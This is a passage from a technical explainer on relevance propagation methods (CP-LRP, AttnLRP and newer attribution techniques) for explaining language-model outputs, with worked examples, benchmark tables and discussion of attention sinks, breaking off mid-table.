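Ali and colleagues hold the attention weights constant, as they do with the scaling factor. The values then receive relevance of 0.8 and 1.0, so the total is still 1.8, and none goes to the attention weights or to the queries and keys used to compute them. This version of LRP is now known as CP-LRP, where CP stands for conservative propagation.

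CP-LRP can understate the importance of words that direct attention to other words. Suppose a prompt contains a long biography followed by the question "When did she move to Paris?" The question may affect the answer mainly by directing attention to the sentence with the date. CP-LRP gives relevance to the date, whose value the attention head passed on, but gives the question no relevance for directing the head there.

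AttnLRP divides the relevance of each product equally between the attention weight and the value. The reason is that a product is zero if either factor is zero, so neither contributes anything without the other. Shapley values with zero as the starting point also give each factor half. The token that contributed 0.8 therefore passes 0.4 to its value and 0.4 to its weight, and the token that contributed 1.0 passes 0.5 to each. (Applying the ε-rule to both factors without halving would double the total.) The attention weights now have a combined relevance of 0.9, which has to continue back through the softmax function to the attention scores. The rule for this step is

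*R*ᵢ(score) = *x*ᵢ [ *R*ᵢ(weight) − *s*ᵢ Σⱼ *R*ⱼ(weight) ]

where *x*ᵢ is the attention score of token *i*, *s*ᵢ is its attention weight, and the sum is the relevance of all the attention weights together. Scores of 1.386 and 0 produce the weights 0.8 and 0.2, so:

1.386 × (0.4 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 1.386 × (−0.32) = −0.444

0 × (0.5 − 0.2 × 0.9) = 0

| | Token with value 1 | Token with value 5 | Total |
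|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP: values | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| AttnLRP: values | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| AttnLRP: attention weights | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| AttnLRP: attention scores | −0.444 | 0 | −0.444 |

The number is negative, even though the token received most of the attention, because the token's value of 1 is below the head's output of 1.8. Attending to it more therefore lowers the output. If both scores had been 0, the tokens would have had equal weights and the output would have been 3, so the score of 1.386 lowered the output by 1.2.

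The total also changes at this step, from 0.9 to −0.444. The difference of 1.344 goes to a bias term rather than the prompt. This makes some sense, because the softmax function produces equal weights even when every score is 0, so the scores can't be responsible for all of the output. The AttnLRP paper counts this relevance as preserved because it treats a bias as an additional unit. Even so, only 0.9 − 0.444 = 0.456 of the original 1.8 continues towards the prompt. AttnLRP's scores are therefore more useful for comparing tokens than as exact shares of the logit.

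The bias term also contains an approximation error. Since the attention weights get half the relevance, an exact calculation would assign the scores half of their actual effect, or −0.6. The rule gives −0.444 because it uses the slope of the softmax function at the current scores, and that slope changes with the scores. The error is larger when a head concentrates on one token. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, half the actual effect would be −0.98, but the rule gives −0.09. You et al. describe a similar error for large scores that are close together, where the attention looks evenly spread although removing one token could change it a lot.

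A simpler rule would pass the 0.4 and 0.5 straight on to the scores. But one of the scores is 0, and the next step divides by the score, so a relevance of 0.5 there would become enormous. *AttnLRP* gives an example from the open-weight model Llama 2, which read an article about Mount Everest and answered a question about how high an expedition had climbed in 1922. With the simpler rule, the tokens' relevance reached about ±10¹⁵ and the heatmap looked like random noise, whereas AttnLRP and CP-LRP kept the relevance between −4 and 4.

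AttnLRP then passes relevance from the scores back to the queries and keys. A score is a sum of products of query and key entries, so the query and the key again receive half each, or −0.222 in the example. Many recent models also multiply two prompt-dependent numbers in their feed-forward blocks, and AttnLRP splits the relevance equally there too.

You et al. object that if relevance is split equally between two multiplied numbers, each number's share depends on how a programmer groups the calculation. Take 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the program computes 2 × 3 first, the 4 receives 12 and the other two numbers receive 6 each. If it computes 3 × 4 first, the 2 receives 12 and the others receive 6 each. The answer is the same both times, and each number's leave-one-out score is 24 either way. The researchers confirmed the problem in a small image network that had attention without a softmax function.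 Ordinary attention doesn't allow the same regrouping because the softmax comes between the multiplications, so it is less clear how much this matters for a chatbot.

But the softmax rule has a similar weakness. Adding 1 to both scores in the example doesn't change the attention weights or the output, yet it changes the scores' relevance from −0.444 and 0 to −0.764 and 0.320. So we can't call either AttnLRP or CP-LRP the one correct way to divide the score. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes both as the same backward procedure with different choices about where relevance may go, and only faithfulness tests can show which choices work better.

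### Computing relevance with gradients

Deep-learning software already includes a backward pass, because training needs gradients, which measure the output's response to small changes. In the small network, raising A by 0.1 raises H1 by 0.1 and H2 by 0.05, so A's gradient is 1.5. B's gradient is −1 + 2 = 1. Multiplying each gradient by the input's value gives

A: 1.5 × 2 = 3

B: 1 × 1 = 1

which are the same numbers that LRP produced. This method, called gradient times input, matches the ε-rule (with ε at zero) wherever a network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds.

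To make it match LRP in the rest of a transformer, programmers can freeze certain numbers. The software still uses a frozen number to compute the answer, but treats it as a constant when it computes gradients. Ali and colleagues used this trick for the scaling factor and the attention weights. Arras and colleagues extended it to AttnLRP and proved that it gives the same results as applying the rules one by one. The changes are:

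- **Normalisation:** freeze the scaling factor.
- **Activation functions:** write the output *g*(*z*) as *z* × [*g*(*z*)/*z*] and freeze the part in brackets.
- **Attention in CP-LRP:** freeze the attention weights.
- **Products in AttnLRP:** compute half the product as usual and add a frozen copy of that half. The sum equals the original product, but its gradients are half as large.
- **Softmax in AttnLRP:** change nothing, because the rule for this step is already gradient times input.

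This doesn't alter the model's answer, and it avoids the divisions in the ε-rule, so the analyst doesn't need to choose an ε. LXT, the software that accompanies *AttnLRP*, offers a fast version and a slower one that applies each rule explicitly. According to LXT's documentation, LRP is patented and free to use only for personal and scientific purposes.

The trick also shows that relevance is gradient times input for a simplified copy of the model, in which parts of the computation stay fixed when the prompt changes. The copy gives the same answer as the original model to this prompt, but their answers might differ if the prompt changed.

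Each token enters the model as a vector. The calculation produces one number for each entry in that vector, and the analyst adds these numbers to get the token's relevance. If the answer has several tokens, the analyst can repeat the calculation for each one and add the heatmaps together. For later tokens, the calculation assigns some relevance to the earlier part of the answer as well as to the prompt.

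### Why this token and not that one?

Starting from the logit of "Arctic" explains why that logit was high, which is often not what the user wants to know. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) illustrates the problem with GPT-2, which continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attribution methods usually pointed to "from", the last word before the answer. That word matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why GPT-2 predicted "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking".

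Yin and Neubig instead asked which words led the model to choose one token over a specific alternative. "Dog" favoured "barking" over "crying", and "stop" favoured "barking" over "walking", presumably because people seldom want to stop a dog from walking. They used gradients and leave-one-out rather than LRP, but the idea carries over easily. An analyst starts the backward pass from the difference between two logits:

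starting relevance = logit(chosen token) − logit(alternative)

Positive relevance then means that a word favoured the chosen token, and negative relevance means that it favoured the alternative. Leaving ε aside, the result is the same as computing relevance for each token separately and subtracting, because every rule multiplies the relevance it receives by numbers that are already fixed once the model has read the prompt. Adding invented scores for "wild", with its logit of 4, to the earlier ones for "Arctic" gives:

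| | "Ice" | "bears" | "live in the" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance for "Arctic" | 2.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 6 |
| Relevance for "wild" | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 4 |
| "Arctic" over "wild" | 2.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 2 |

"Bears" has the highest score of any prompt word for "Arctic", but its score for "wild" is slightly higher, so it counts against "Arctic" when the two are compared. "Live in the" contributes equally to both and cancels out. An attention map can't show which of the two answers a word favors.

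*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined this approach with AttnLRP to study mistakes by small open-weight models. In one case, a user asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style and forbade commas, but the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion weights, wrote a comma where it could have written "and". The researchers traced the difference between the two logits. The word "commas" in the instruction should have had negative relevance, as evidence against writing one, but it clearly did so only in the version with 4 billion weights. The heatmap located the failure in the smaller model's handling of the instruction, but it doesn't explain why that model handled it badly.

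Contrastive attribution needs a suitable alternative token, and there isn't always one. Tan and colleagues looked for the earliest token at which the model went wrong and required that replacing only that token put the model back on a correct path. Depending on the set of tasks, only 17 to 41 per cent of the failures met their conditions. They also left out token pairs whose logits differed by 1 or less, because differences in rounding can shift the gap by up to about 0.5.

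In the remaining cases, the heatmap alone revealed a likely reason for most failures in following instructions, using tools and writing code, but many mathematical errors stayed unexplained. In one, the model had worked out that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4 and then wrote the digit 0 instead of 1. Knowing which earlier tokens favoured the 0 doesn't help much, because the mistake was probably in how the model calculated the power.

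Attention sinks also affect AttnLRP. Tan and colleagues found that the marker at the start of the text and other special tokens often received far more relevance than their meaning justified. They showed these tokens in grey and left them out when scaling the colours.

### Relevance inside the network

The backward pass goes through every unit on its way to the prompt, so it also gives the relevance of each neuron. *AttnLRP* demonstrates this with Phi-1.5, an open-weight model, which continued the prompt "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". The researchers ranked the neurons in the feed-forward blocks by their relevance to that token, and neuron 3948 in layer 17 stood out.

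To find out what the neuron did, they searched summaries of Wikipedia articles for the sentences that activated it most, then used AttnLRP again, this time starting from the neuron's own activity, to see which words in those sentences were responsible. The sentences were about cold, such as temperatures in January. They also examined the neuron's effect on the output. When it is active, it adds a fixed vector to the running total, and this vector raises the logits of words including "freezing", "Arctic", "skiing" and "Rudolph".

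Finally, they changed the model's behaviour. They had used the prompt "Children love to eat sugar and" to find a neuron associated with sweets. When they switched off the cold neuron and strongly amplified the sweets neuron, the model completed "Ice bears live in the" with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying another neuron, associated with dryness, changed the answer to "desert".

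This comes closer to showing how the model reached "Arctic" than a heatmap of the prompt does, because it identifies a step between the prompt and the answer. But the candy-store experiment combined two changes, and amplifying a neuron for sweets strongly enough might produce an answer about sweets regardless of the cold neuron. Switching off neuron 3948 on its own would better test whether "Arctic" depended on it. The researchers also chose their few examples because they worked well as demonstrations.

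Tan and colleagues traced how relevance builds up from layer to layer. In one case, the user asked a model to repeat a request word for word and then suggest two product names in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, the model should have opened the brackets, but it wrote "First", the opening word of the instruction to repeat. The heatmap showed strong evidence for both the bracket and "First", and no obvious reason for the error. The analysis by layer showed that the evidence for the bracket became stronger than the evidence for "First" at layer 16, where the bracket's relevance rose from 6.7 to 14.0. Contributions in later layers then favoured "First", whose final logit was 5.25 higher. This analysis identifies which layers to investigate, but doesn't show what they computed.

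*RelP* (2025) uses LRP to search for circuits, like the one OpenAI found for matching quotation marks. The most direct way to find circuits is to replace a unit's value with the value it has on a different prompt and see how the output changes. Gradients can estimate these effects without a separate run for each unit, as in OpenAI's work on features, but the estimates are unreliable in very large models. *RelP* replaces the gradients with quantities from LRP to reduce this error.

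### Does a word's position deserve relevance?

Attention alone can't register word order, so a transformer also needs information about each token's position. Some models add a learned position vector to each token's vector before the first layer. Others, including the Llama models, use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys in every layer by angles that depend on position. The attention score between two tokens then depends on how far apart they are.

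In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier versions of LRP lose some of the relevance because they overlook positional information. They propose treating every input as a token paired with its position. Where the model adds the two vectors, the ε-rule can divide the relevance between them. If an entry is 3 in the token's vector and 1 in the position vector, and their sum has a relevance of 2, the token receives 1.5 and the position 0.5. For rotary encoding, they follow AttnLRP back to the rotated queries and keys and pass half of the relevance there to the rotations, separately in each layer. They then add the positive relevance of a token and its positions to get a single score.

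They compared the method with AttnLRP by masking tokens in order of relevance and measuring how the models' predictions changed. One set of results was as follows, with higher scores being better:

| Model and task | AttnLRP | Position only | Token and position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, film reviews | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| Llama 3 8B, multiple-choice questions | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
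| Llama 3 8B, next word in Wikipedia | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |

The combined method performed best each time, but by small margins. A separate measure of error fell by 14.5 per cent for Llama 2, by about 8 per cent for the multiple-choice questions and by 3 per cent for Wikipedia. Bakish and colleagues report an improvement of 51 per cent for the smallest model they tested, but their own figures show that this was the result for the version that used only positions, and that the improvement for the combined method was 39 per cent.

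Positions alone did nearly as well as AttnLRP, and better on the multiple-choice questions. But including positions accounts for only part of the gain. When the researchers stopped collecting positive relevance separately in each layer, the score for Llama 2 fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. Keeping only positive relevance also has a drawback, because the final scores can no longer show that a word counted against the answer. And since each token gets one combined score, a user who sees "Ice" highlighted can't tell whether the word itself mattered or its place at the start of the sentence.

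## How accurate are relevance scores on language models?

No one knows the true relevance scores for a ChatGPT-like model, so researchers can't check a heatmap against the right answer. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) calls evaluating attributions for free-form text "inherently ill-posed" for this reason. Researchers instead test the scores indirectly, either by deleting words in order of relevance and watching the output change, or by using tasks where people already know which word should decide the answer. On both tests, AttnLRP usually finds important words far more often than chance, but whether it beats other methods depends on the model and the task.

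### Deleting words in order of relevance

If the scores are right, deleting the most relevant tokens first should make the answer's logit collapse, and deleting the least relevant first should leave it almost unchanged until near the end. For "Ice bears live in the", an invented result for the logit of "Arctic" might look like this:

| Tokens deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
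| Most relevant first | 6.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Least relevant first | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Gap | 0 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 0 |

The score is the area between the two curves. Each deletion removes a fifth of the text, so the area is (2.3 + 4.1 + 4.0 + 1.7)/5 = 2.42. A random ranking would score about 0 on average, and the reversed ranking would score −2.42.

This test handles repetition better than leave-one-out. Deleting either word from "Superb, brilliant" may not change the rating, but deleting both should lower it. The test also removes the same number of tokens at each step for every method, which avoids the flaw that Huang and Chan found in tests where some methods erase more text than others.

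Like other perturbation methods, the test still produces broken sentences, and its results depend on what replaces a deleted token. Some researchers use a blank or a vector of zeros, while ReAgent, a method described in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), swaps in plausible alternatives. The test also checks only the order of the scores. An explanation that gave "bears" 2.8 and "Ice" 2.4 would get the same result as one that gave them 280 and 2.4, as long as the other words scored lower than both.

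Most people who look at a heatmap want to know what the model would have answered without a particular word, so it is reasonable to judge LRP by how well it predicts this, even though it wasn't designed to.

### Tasks where people know the deciding word

In the second kind of test, a model might read "Polar bears live in the Arctic. Penguins live in the Antarctic." and answer a question about where polar bears live. Researchers can check whether the token with the highest relevance score falls inside the part of the text that contains the answer, "Arctic."

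They can also measure how well all the tokens with positive relevance match that part:

overlap = tokens in both ÷ tokens in either

If the answer has four tokens and six tokens have positive relevance, including three in the answer, the overlap is 3/(4 + 6 − 3) = 0.43.

This test avoids broken sentences but assumes that the model used the evidence a person would use. The model may have learned where polar bears live during training, and it certainly needed the question as well as the answer. A program that just searched the text for the word "Arctic" would get a perfect score without examining the model. The paper that introduced AttnLRP classes this as a test of plausibility and describes its assumption as not entirely accurate. The researchers also used only questions that the model had answered correctly, where it is more likely to have relied on the right words. The results therefore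 don't cover wrong answers, though people often want an explanation because an answer looks wrong.

### The first results for AttnLRP

In 2024, the AttnLRP researchers ran the deletion test on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, using film reviews and Wikipedia text. For question answering they used Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5-XL, also open-weight models. The last two columns give the share of questions for which the top token was in the answer, followed by the overlap:

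| Method | Film reviews | Wikipedia | Mixtral | Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 | 3%, 0.09 | 3%, 0.08 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56%, 0.35 | 60%, 0.39 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 5%, 0.10 | 2%, 0.08 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91%, 0.40 | 94%, 0.53 |
| AtMan | −0.20 | 3.31 | 86%, 0.83 | 88%, 0.80 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50%, 0.40 | 91%, 0.83 |
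| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96%, 0.72 | 94%, 0.84 |

The areas for film reviews and Wikipedia are on different scales, so the table doesn't show that AttnLRP was four times as accurate on Wikipedia.

Attention rollout did worse than random scores on both deletion tests. The words it ranked lowest mattered more than those it ranked highest. This may be because one-way attention biases rollout towards the beginning of a text, as Abnar and Zuidema had warned. Weighting the rollout by gradients, which ties it to a particular output, brought its results close to AttnLRP's on Wikipedia.

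The two kinds of test can give very different results for the same method. AtMan, which suppresses tokens inside the attention heads and measures the effect, matched the answer better than AttnLRP on Mixtral, with an overlap of 0.83 against 0.72. But its ranking of the words in film reviews was no better than chance. A method that can find a short answer in a paragraph may be useless when the evidence is spread over a whole review.

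AttnLRP's largest advantage over CP-LRP was on Mixtral, where its top-scoring token was right for 96 per cent of the questions, compared with 50 per cent for CP-LRP. On Flan-T5-XL the difference was 3 points. The researchers attribute this to the models' designs. Mixtral sends each token through a few of several parallel feed-forward networks and multiplies more pairs of prompt-dependent numbers, which AttnLRP has rules for. This explanation is sensible, but the researchers who reported these results also invented AttnLRP.

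### A grammar test with a surprising reversal

Arras and colleagues, some of whom also worked on AttnLRP, tested it in 2025 on a task where the right explanation is clearer. English verbs agree with their subjects, so in "The keys to the cabinet are", the word "keys" should be the reason a model prefers "are" to "is". The researchers collected about 29,000 examples from real text, used a grammar program to find each verb's subject, and explained the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. They counted only examples where the model chose the correct form.

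They compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP with ALTI-Logit, another method that divides up the logit. ALTI-Logit traces what the attention blocks contributed back to the prompt, but stops when it reaches a feed-forward block. The table shows how often one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject:

| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 87% | 89% | 69% | 61% |
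| CP-LRP | 74% | 82% | 69% | 75% |
| AttnLRP | 71% | 78% | 88% | 89% |
| Plain gradient | 59% | 58% | 28% | 28% |
| Random scores | 28% | 28% | 24% | 24% |

AttnLRP was clearly the best method on Llama 3 and the worst of the three on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal, since the two models have mostly similar components.

Part of the reason may be that ALTI-Logit gives high relevance to the marker at the start of Llama's texts, which can take up one of the top two places. But this wouldn't explain why AttnLRP and CP-LRP also swapped ranks. The tests on BERT, a model that fills in missing words, didn't include ALTI-Logit. In those tests, AttnLRP beat CP-LRP but only tied with plain gradients on the smaller version of BERT. An analyst therefore has to test a method on the model in question rather than rely on its average record.

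Another measure is 1 divided by the subject's rank, so that second place scores 0.5, and it produced much the same order of methods. A further measure is the share of all positive relevance that falls on the subject. AttnLRP had the highest share on the smaller Llama model, but this was only 39 per cent, so most of the positive relevance was on other words even when the subject stood out.

The third measure counts a token as correct if it belongs to the subject and has positive relevance, or if it belongs to another word and does not have positive relevance. Random scores got 50 per cent, while AttnLRP got only 38 per cent on the same Llama model. Arras and colleagues concluded that the measure was flawed because it is based on the false assumption that only the subject can support the verb. In "These keys are", for instance, "These" is also evidence for "are". Still, a user who treated every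 word with slightly positive relevance as a reason for the answer would have a long list of reasons.

Mistakes in the answers treated as correct can badly distort such a test. An earlier benchmark marked the first subject in each sentence as the correct answer, even when it belonged to a different verb. ALTI-Logit's rank score on GPT-2 was about 0.60 with that benchmark and 0.81 with the corrected version. The grammar program that Arras and colleagues used also makes errors, but these probably affect all the methods about equally.

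### Explaining real mistakes

Both the question-answering test and the grammar test used only correct answers. Tan and colleagues did the opposite in 2026 and used AttnLRP to investigate 926 failures by small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks. They looked for the token at which each answer went wrong and an alternative token that would have put it right:

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Average input, in tokens | Share with a clean token pair |
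|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 54 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Using tools over many steps | 300 | 12,374 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 116 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 169 | 19.6% |

Four large language models each identified what they judged to be the first wrong token, and people checked the cases where at least two of them agreed. On the three benchmarks with reported figures, at least two proposals were within three tokens of each other in 87 to 89 per cent of cases. Finding a suitable replacement for that token was much harder. On IFEval and GAIA2, about two-thirds of all failures were excluded at this stage, usually because no single replacement would have corrected the answer, as when a plan was wrong from the beginning.

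This requirement may be stricter than necessary. For each of 12 failures, the researchers tried three other alternatives, and on average about 7.5 of the 10 most relevant tokens stayed the same. A looser rule would cover more failures, but the relevance scores would then explain why the model preferred one wrong continuation to another that might also fail.

The heatmap revealed a likely reason in most clean cases outside mathematics. When it did, the most common pattern was too little relevance on a word that should have mattered, such as "commas" in the request for an itinerary without any. In other cases, a misleading word had too much relevance. For example, a small Qwen3 model writing a Python function began a range of numbers with "(a" instead of "(min", which would have handled the two limits in either order. The heatmap showed strong relevance on an earlier "(a" in the code, which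 had much less relevance in a larger model.

In one round of checks, the researchers could identify a failure pattern in 18 of 21 instruction-following cases but only 5 of 16 mathematical ones, even after tracing relevance layer by layer.

An appendix covers 57 clean failures from the three benchmarks other than GAIA2. These are apparently a subset, since the percentages above imply about 145. In 23 of the 57 (40 per cent), the heatmap did not help explain the failure. If those 57 are typical, heatmaps provided an explanation for about 60 per cent of failures that had a clean pair. Since 23 per cent of failures had such a pair, that is roughly one failure in seven overall.

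Even that figure depends on human judgement. Two of the researchers labelled the heatmaps independently, and at first they agreed on whether a failure had an explanation in 71 per cent of instruction-following cases, 50 per cent of mathematical ones and 47 per cent of coding ones. After discussing their definitions, they agreed on 88 per cent of a set of 34 coding cases. Since two specialists initially disagreed on about half of the mathematical and coding cases, an untrained user will probably see explanations that aren't there.

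The researchers also checked the scores by masking the most relevant tokens in 60 failures until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with plain gradients. Both versions of LRP succeeded every time. Needing to mask only about two tokens out of dozens or thousands is good evidence that the scores picked out words the error depended on. But the model could still have made a different mistake once it stopped preferring that token, and the researchers didn't report how many randomly chosen tokens they would have had to mask to get the same result.

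Tan and colleagues then applied the same analysis to larger Qwen3 models, which mostly avoided these instruction-following errors. Positive relevance means support for the error, and the instruction's relevance changed from neutral or positive to clearly negative. They take this as evidence that the larger models had improved for the right reason. However, the scores roughly add up to the gap between the two logits, so when the gap turns negative, some of the scores must be negative too. The change in the instruction's score is informative, but relevance also became more negative in the rest of the prompt and in the answer so far. The same caution applies to their finding that relevance shifted most during the training stages when the gap shrank most.

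Models that also take pictures or sound provide more direct evidence. In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) used AttnLRP and found that wrong answers tended to have less relevance on the picture or recording and more on the text. While a model was answering, they adjusted its keys and values to move relevance towards the picture. The accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, an open-weight model, rose from 79.8 to 87.9 per cent on questions about whether an object was in a photo. The share of its captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 52 to 42.7 per cent, though the captions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were there. The picture's total relevance therefore seems to track something the answers depend on, but this doesn't establish that the score of each small patch is accurate.

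### Newer methods that report better results

Several methods published in 2026 report higher accuracy than their competitors, but comparing them with AttnLRP is difficult because they use different tests. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, start with the direction that raises the answer's logit and carry it backwards through the network. They tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B by replacing token vectors with zeros. One measure is the probability of the correct answer when only the top tokens remain, and the other is its probability when those tokens are missing. Averaged over different numbers of tokens, the difference between them, in percentage points, was:

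| Method | Facts | Question answering | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Attention in the last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Average attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

The new method has a large lead on film reviews, but on question answering, averaging the plain attention weights did nearly as well. Attention gave poor results elsewhere, but its better result here makes sense because the model mostly has to pick out a few words from a paragraph, and attention shows where information comes from.

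Jantsch and colleagues did not include AttnLRP in this comparison, but the two methods' rules look nearly equivalent. By default, their method gives half the weight in an attention head to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys, the same proportions that AttnLRP's equal splits produce. It also takes its softmax rule from AttnLRP. AttnLRP might therefore have scored about as well, so these results are no reason to consider it outdated.

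*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compared AttnLRP with a new method, which performed better. The new method learns through training which parts of a network can sustain a behaviour while the other parts receive values from a different prompt. It scored 5.6 on a public benchmark for locating such parts, against 1.95 for the next entry. But it ranks attention heads, neurons and the connections between them, usually for a whole task. An analyst would have to adapt it to explain why one user got a particular answer, and its success is weak evidence about which method best scores the words of a prompt.

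*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) scores the prompt's tokens. It uses gradients and also their rate of change, which can capture effects that a straight-line approximation misses. It reports the best results on five perturbation measures, ahead of a method called GiLOT.

LRP also did well on models of gene activity in cells. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tested it on several such models, two of them built on the language models Gemma 2 and Pythia. The test ranked genes by relevance in one set of cells and masked them in another. LRP was the most faithful method on all three designs, ahead of integrated gradients, gradient times input and attention rollout. The comparison left out the new methods of 2026, and ranking genes averaged over many cells is easier than explaining a single answer.

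Almost every new method gets the best results in the paper that introduces it. Its inventors choose the tests and the competing methods, and they know best how to tune their own. A neutral comparison of AttnLRP with the newer methods, using the same prompts and the same way of deleting words, would be more useful than another paper in which a new method ranks first.

### Why relevance collects on the first token

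Heatmaps from LRP often have a bright spot at the beginning of the text, as attention maps do. *ADAG* (2026), which traces answers back through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, found that in later layers most of the attribution went to the marker at the start of the text. The paper suggests that attention sinks are the cause and leaves the marker out of its results.

A sink can receive relevance without supplying any information, because it controls how much the other tokens supply. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token, whose value is 0, and 0.1 to "bears", whose value is 5. The output is 0.5, all of it from "bears". If the output's relevance is also 0.5, AttnLRP divides it as follows:

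1. "Bears" passes 0.25 to its value and 0.25 to its attention weight. The first token contributed nothing, so its value and weight get 0.
2. Attention scores of 2.197 and 0 would produce these weights. By the softmax rule, the first token's score gets 2.197 × (0 − 0.9 × 0.25) = −0.494, and the score for "bears" gets 0.
3. Half of the −0.494 goes to the query and half to the first token's key.

The first token scores −0.247 and "bears" scores 0.25. The two scores are almost the same size, although only "bears" gave the model any information. The first token's score is negative because the head would have passed on more about "bears" if it had attended less to the first token. CP-LRP doesn't propagate relevance through the attention weights, so it would give the first token a score of zero here. In a real model, an attention sink's value vector is usually small rather than zero.

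The first position becomes an attention sink partly because attention averages value vectors. A head at the first position can attend only to that position, so it passes on a single value vector unchanged. At position 16, a head that attends equally to all available positions averages 16 vectors. If their entries vary independently with variance *v*, the average has variance *v*/16. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trace sinks to this difference in variance, which a few very active neurons in the feed-forward blocks then greatly enlarge. They created sinks at other positions either by changing which tokens a position could attend to or by increasing the variance of a chosen token.

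Both the opening marker and the first position attract attention. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped the marker with the 16th token of each text. An attention sink appeared at the marker's new position, but another remained at the first position, whatever token was now there. In Llama 2 7B, the strength of the sink at the first position fell only from 0.93 to 0.92.

Leaving the marker out of a heatmap is sensible, but it can hide part of the explanation. In one mathematical error that Tan and colleagues examined, the model's preference for the wrong token came overwhelmingly from the marker and hardly at all from the reasoning in the text, which they interpreted as a bias within the model. A user who saw only the remaining words, with the colours rescaled to fill the range, might have concluded that one of those words caused the error.

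### What a user can safely infer

Suppose an AttnLRP heatmap of an open-weight model shows "Ice" in strong red for "Arctic" over "wild", and "Ice" isn't the first token. A user could reasonably expect that changing "Ice" would weaken the model's preference for "Arctic". The deletion and masking tests support this for the top-ranked words. It would still be only a prediction, but the user could check it in seconds by entering "Brown bears live in the".

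A pale word is harder to interpret because it may have been irrelevant, another word may have supplied the same information, or its positive and negative contributions may have cancelled out. The heatmap alone therefore can't show whether a model ignored an instruction. Small differences in colour, such as "Ice" being slightly darker than "bears", are also weak evidence, because the ranking of two versions of the same method can reverse from one model to another.

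The colours are also a poor guide to how the answer would change if someone rewrote the prompt. Arora and colleagues cite a mathematical result showing that attribution methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to small changes in its input. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output being explained, and linear if its scores for two models added together are the sum of the scores for each. The result applies to integrated gradients. It may not apply to AttnLRP, which isn't strictly complete because biases absorb some of the relevance, but AttnLRP's rules don't guarantee that it would do better.

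## What would it take to apply these methods to ChatGPT?

OpenAI could run attention analysis or LRP on ChatGPT's answers today, because it has the model weights and can record the exact text each model received. It would still have to decide which parts of an answer to explain, how to treat text that users never see, and how much computing power to use. Outsiders can only study a similar model, query ChatGPT repeatedly, or ask OpenAI for help.

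### Choosing what to explain in a long answer

LRP normally starts from the score of one token, but an answer may have 300 tokens. *AttnLRP* explained all the tokens of the two-word answer "Ibn Sina" at once, and the same approach works for longer answers. One backward pass from the logits of all 300 tokens gives the same result as adding up 300 separate heatmaps. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) similarly used AttnLRP to score how the words of a prompt contributed to entire algorithms that a language model wrote.

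Adding heatmaps together can hide important words. Suppose a user asks where polar bears and penguins live. The word "penguins" might have a relevance of 3 for "Antarctic" in one sentence of the answer and −3 for "Arctic" in another. In the combined heatmap it would score 0, although it affected both sentences. A separate heatmap for each sentence avoids this cancellation and needs only one backward pass per sentence.

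The heatmap also depends on which score OpenAI chooses to explain. If it added up logits, words like "the" and "of" would count as much as the words that carry the facts. It could use the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities instead, but these barely change once the model is nearly certain. For a token with a probability of 99 per cent, raising the logit by 0.1 raises the log probability by only about 0.001, so the heatmap for a very confident answer would be almost blank. Comparing the answer with an alternative is more informative, but someone has to supply the alternative, and Tan and colleagues found with real mistakes that replacing a single token is often not enough.

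### Text that the user never sees

Suppose the model receives 10,000 tokens before it starts its visible answer: 1,500 of standing instructions, 6,480 of search results, 2,000 of its own reasoning and 20 from the user's question. Leaving aside what biases absorb, an invented result for a gap of 2 between two logits might be:

| Part of the input | Tokens | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
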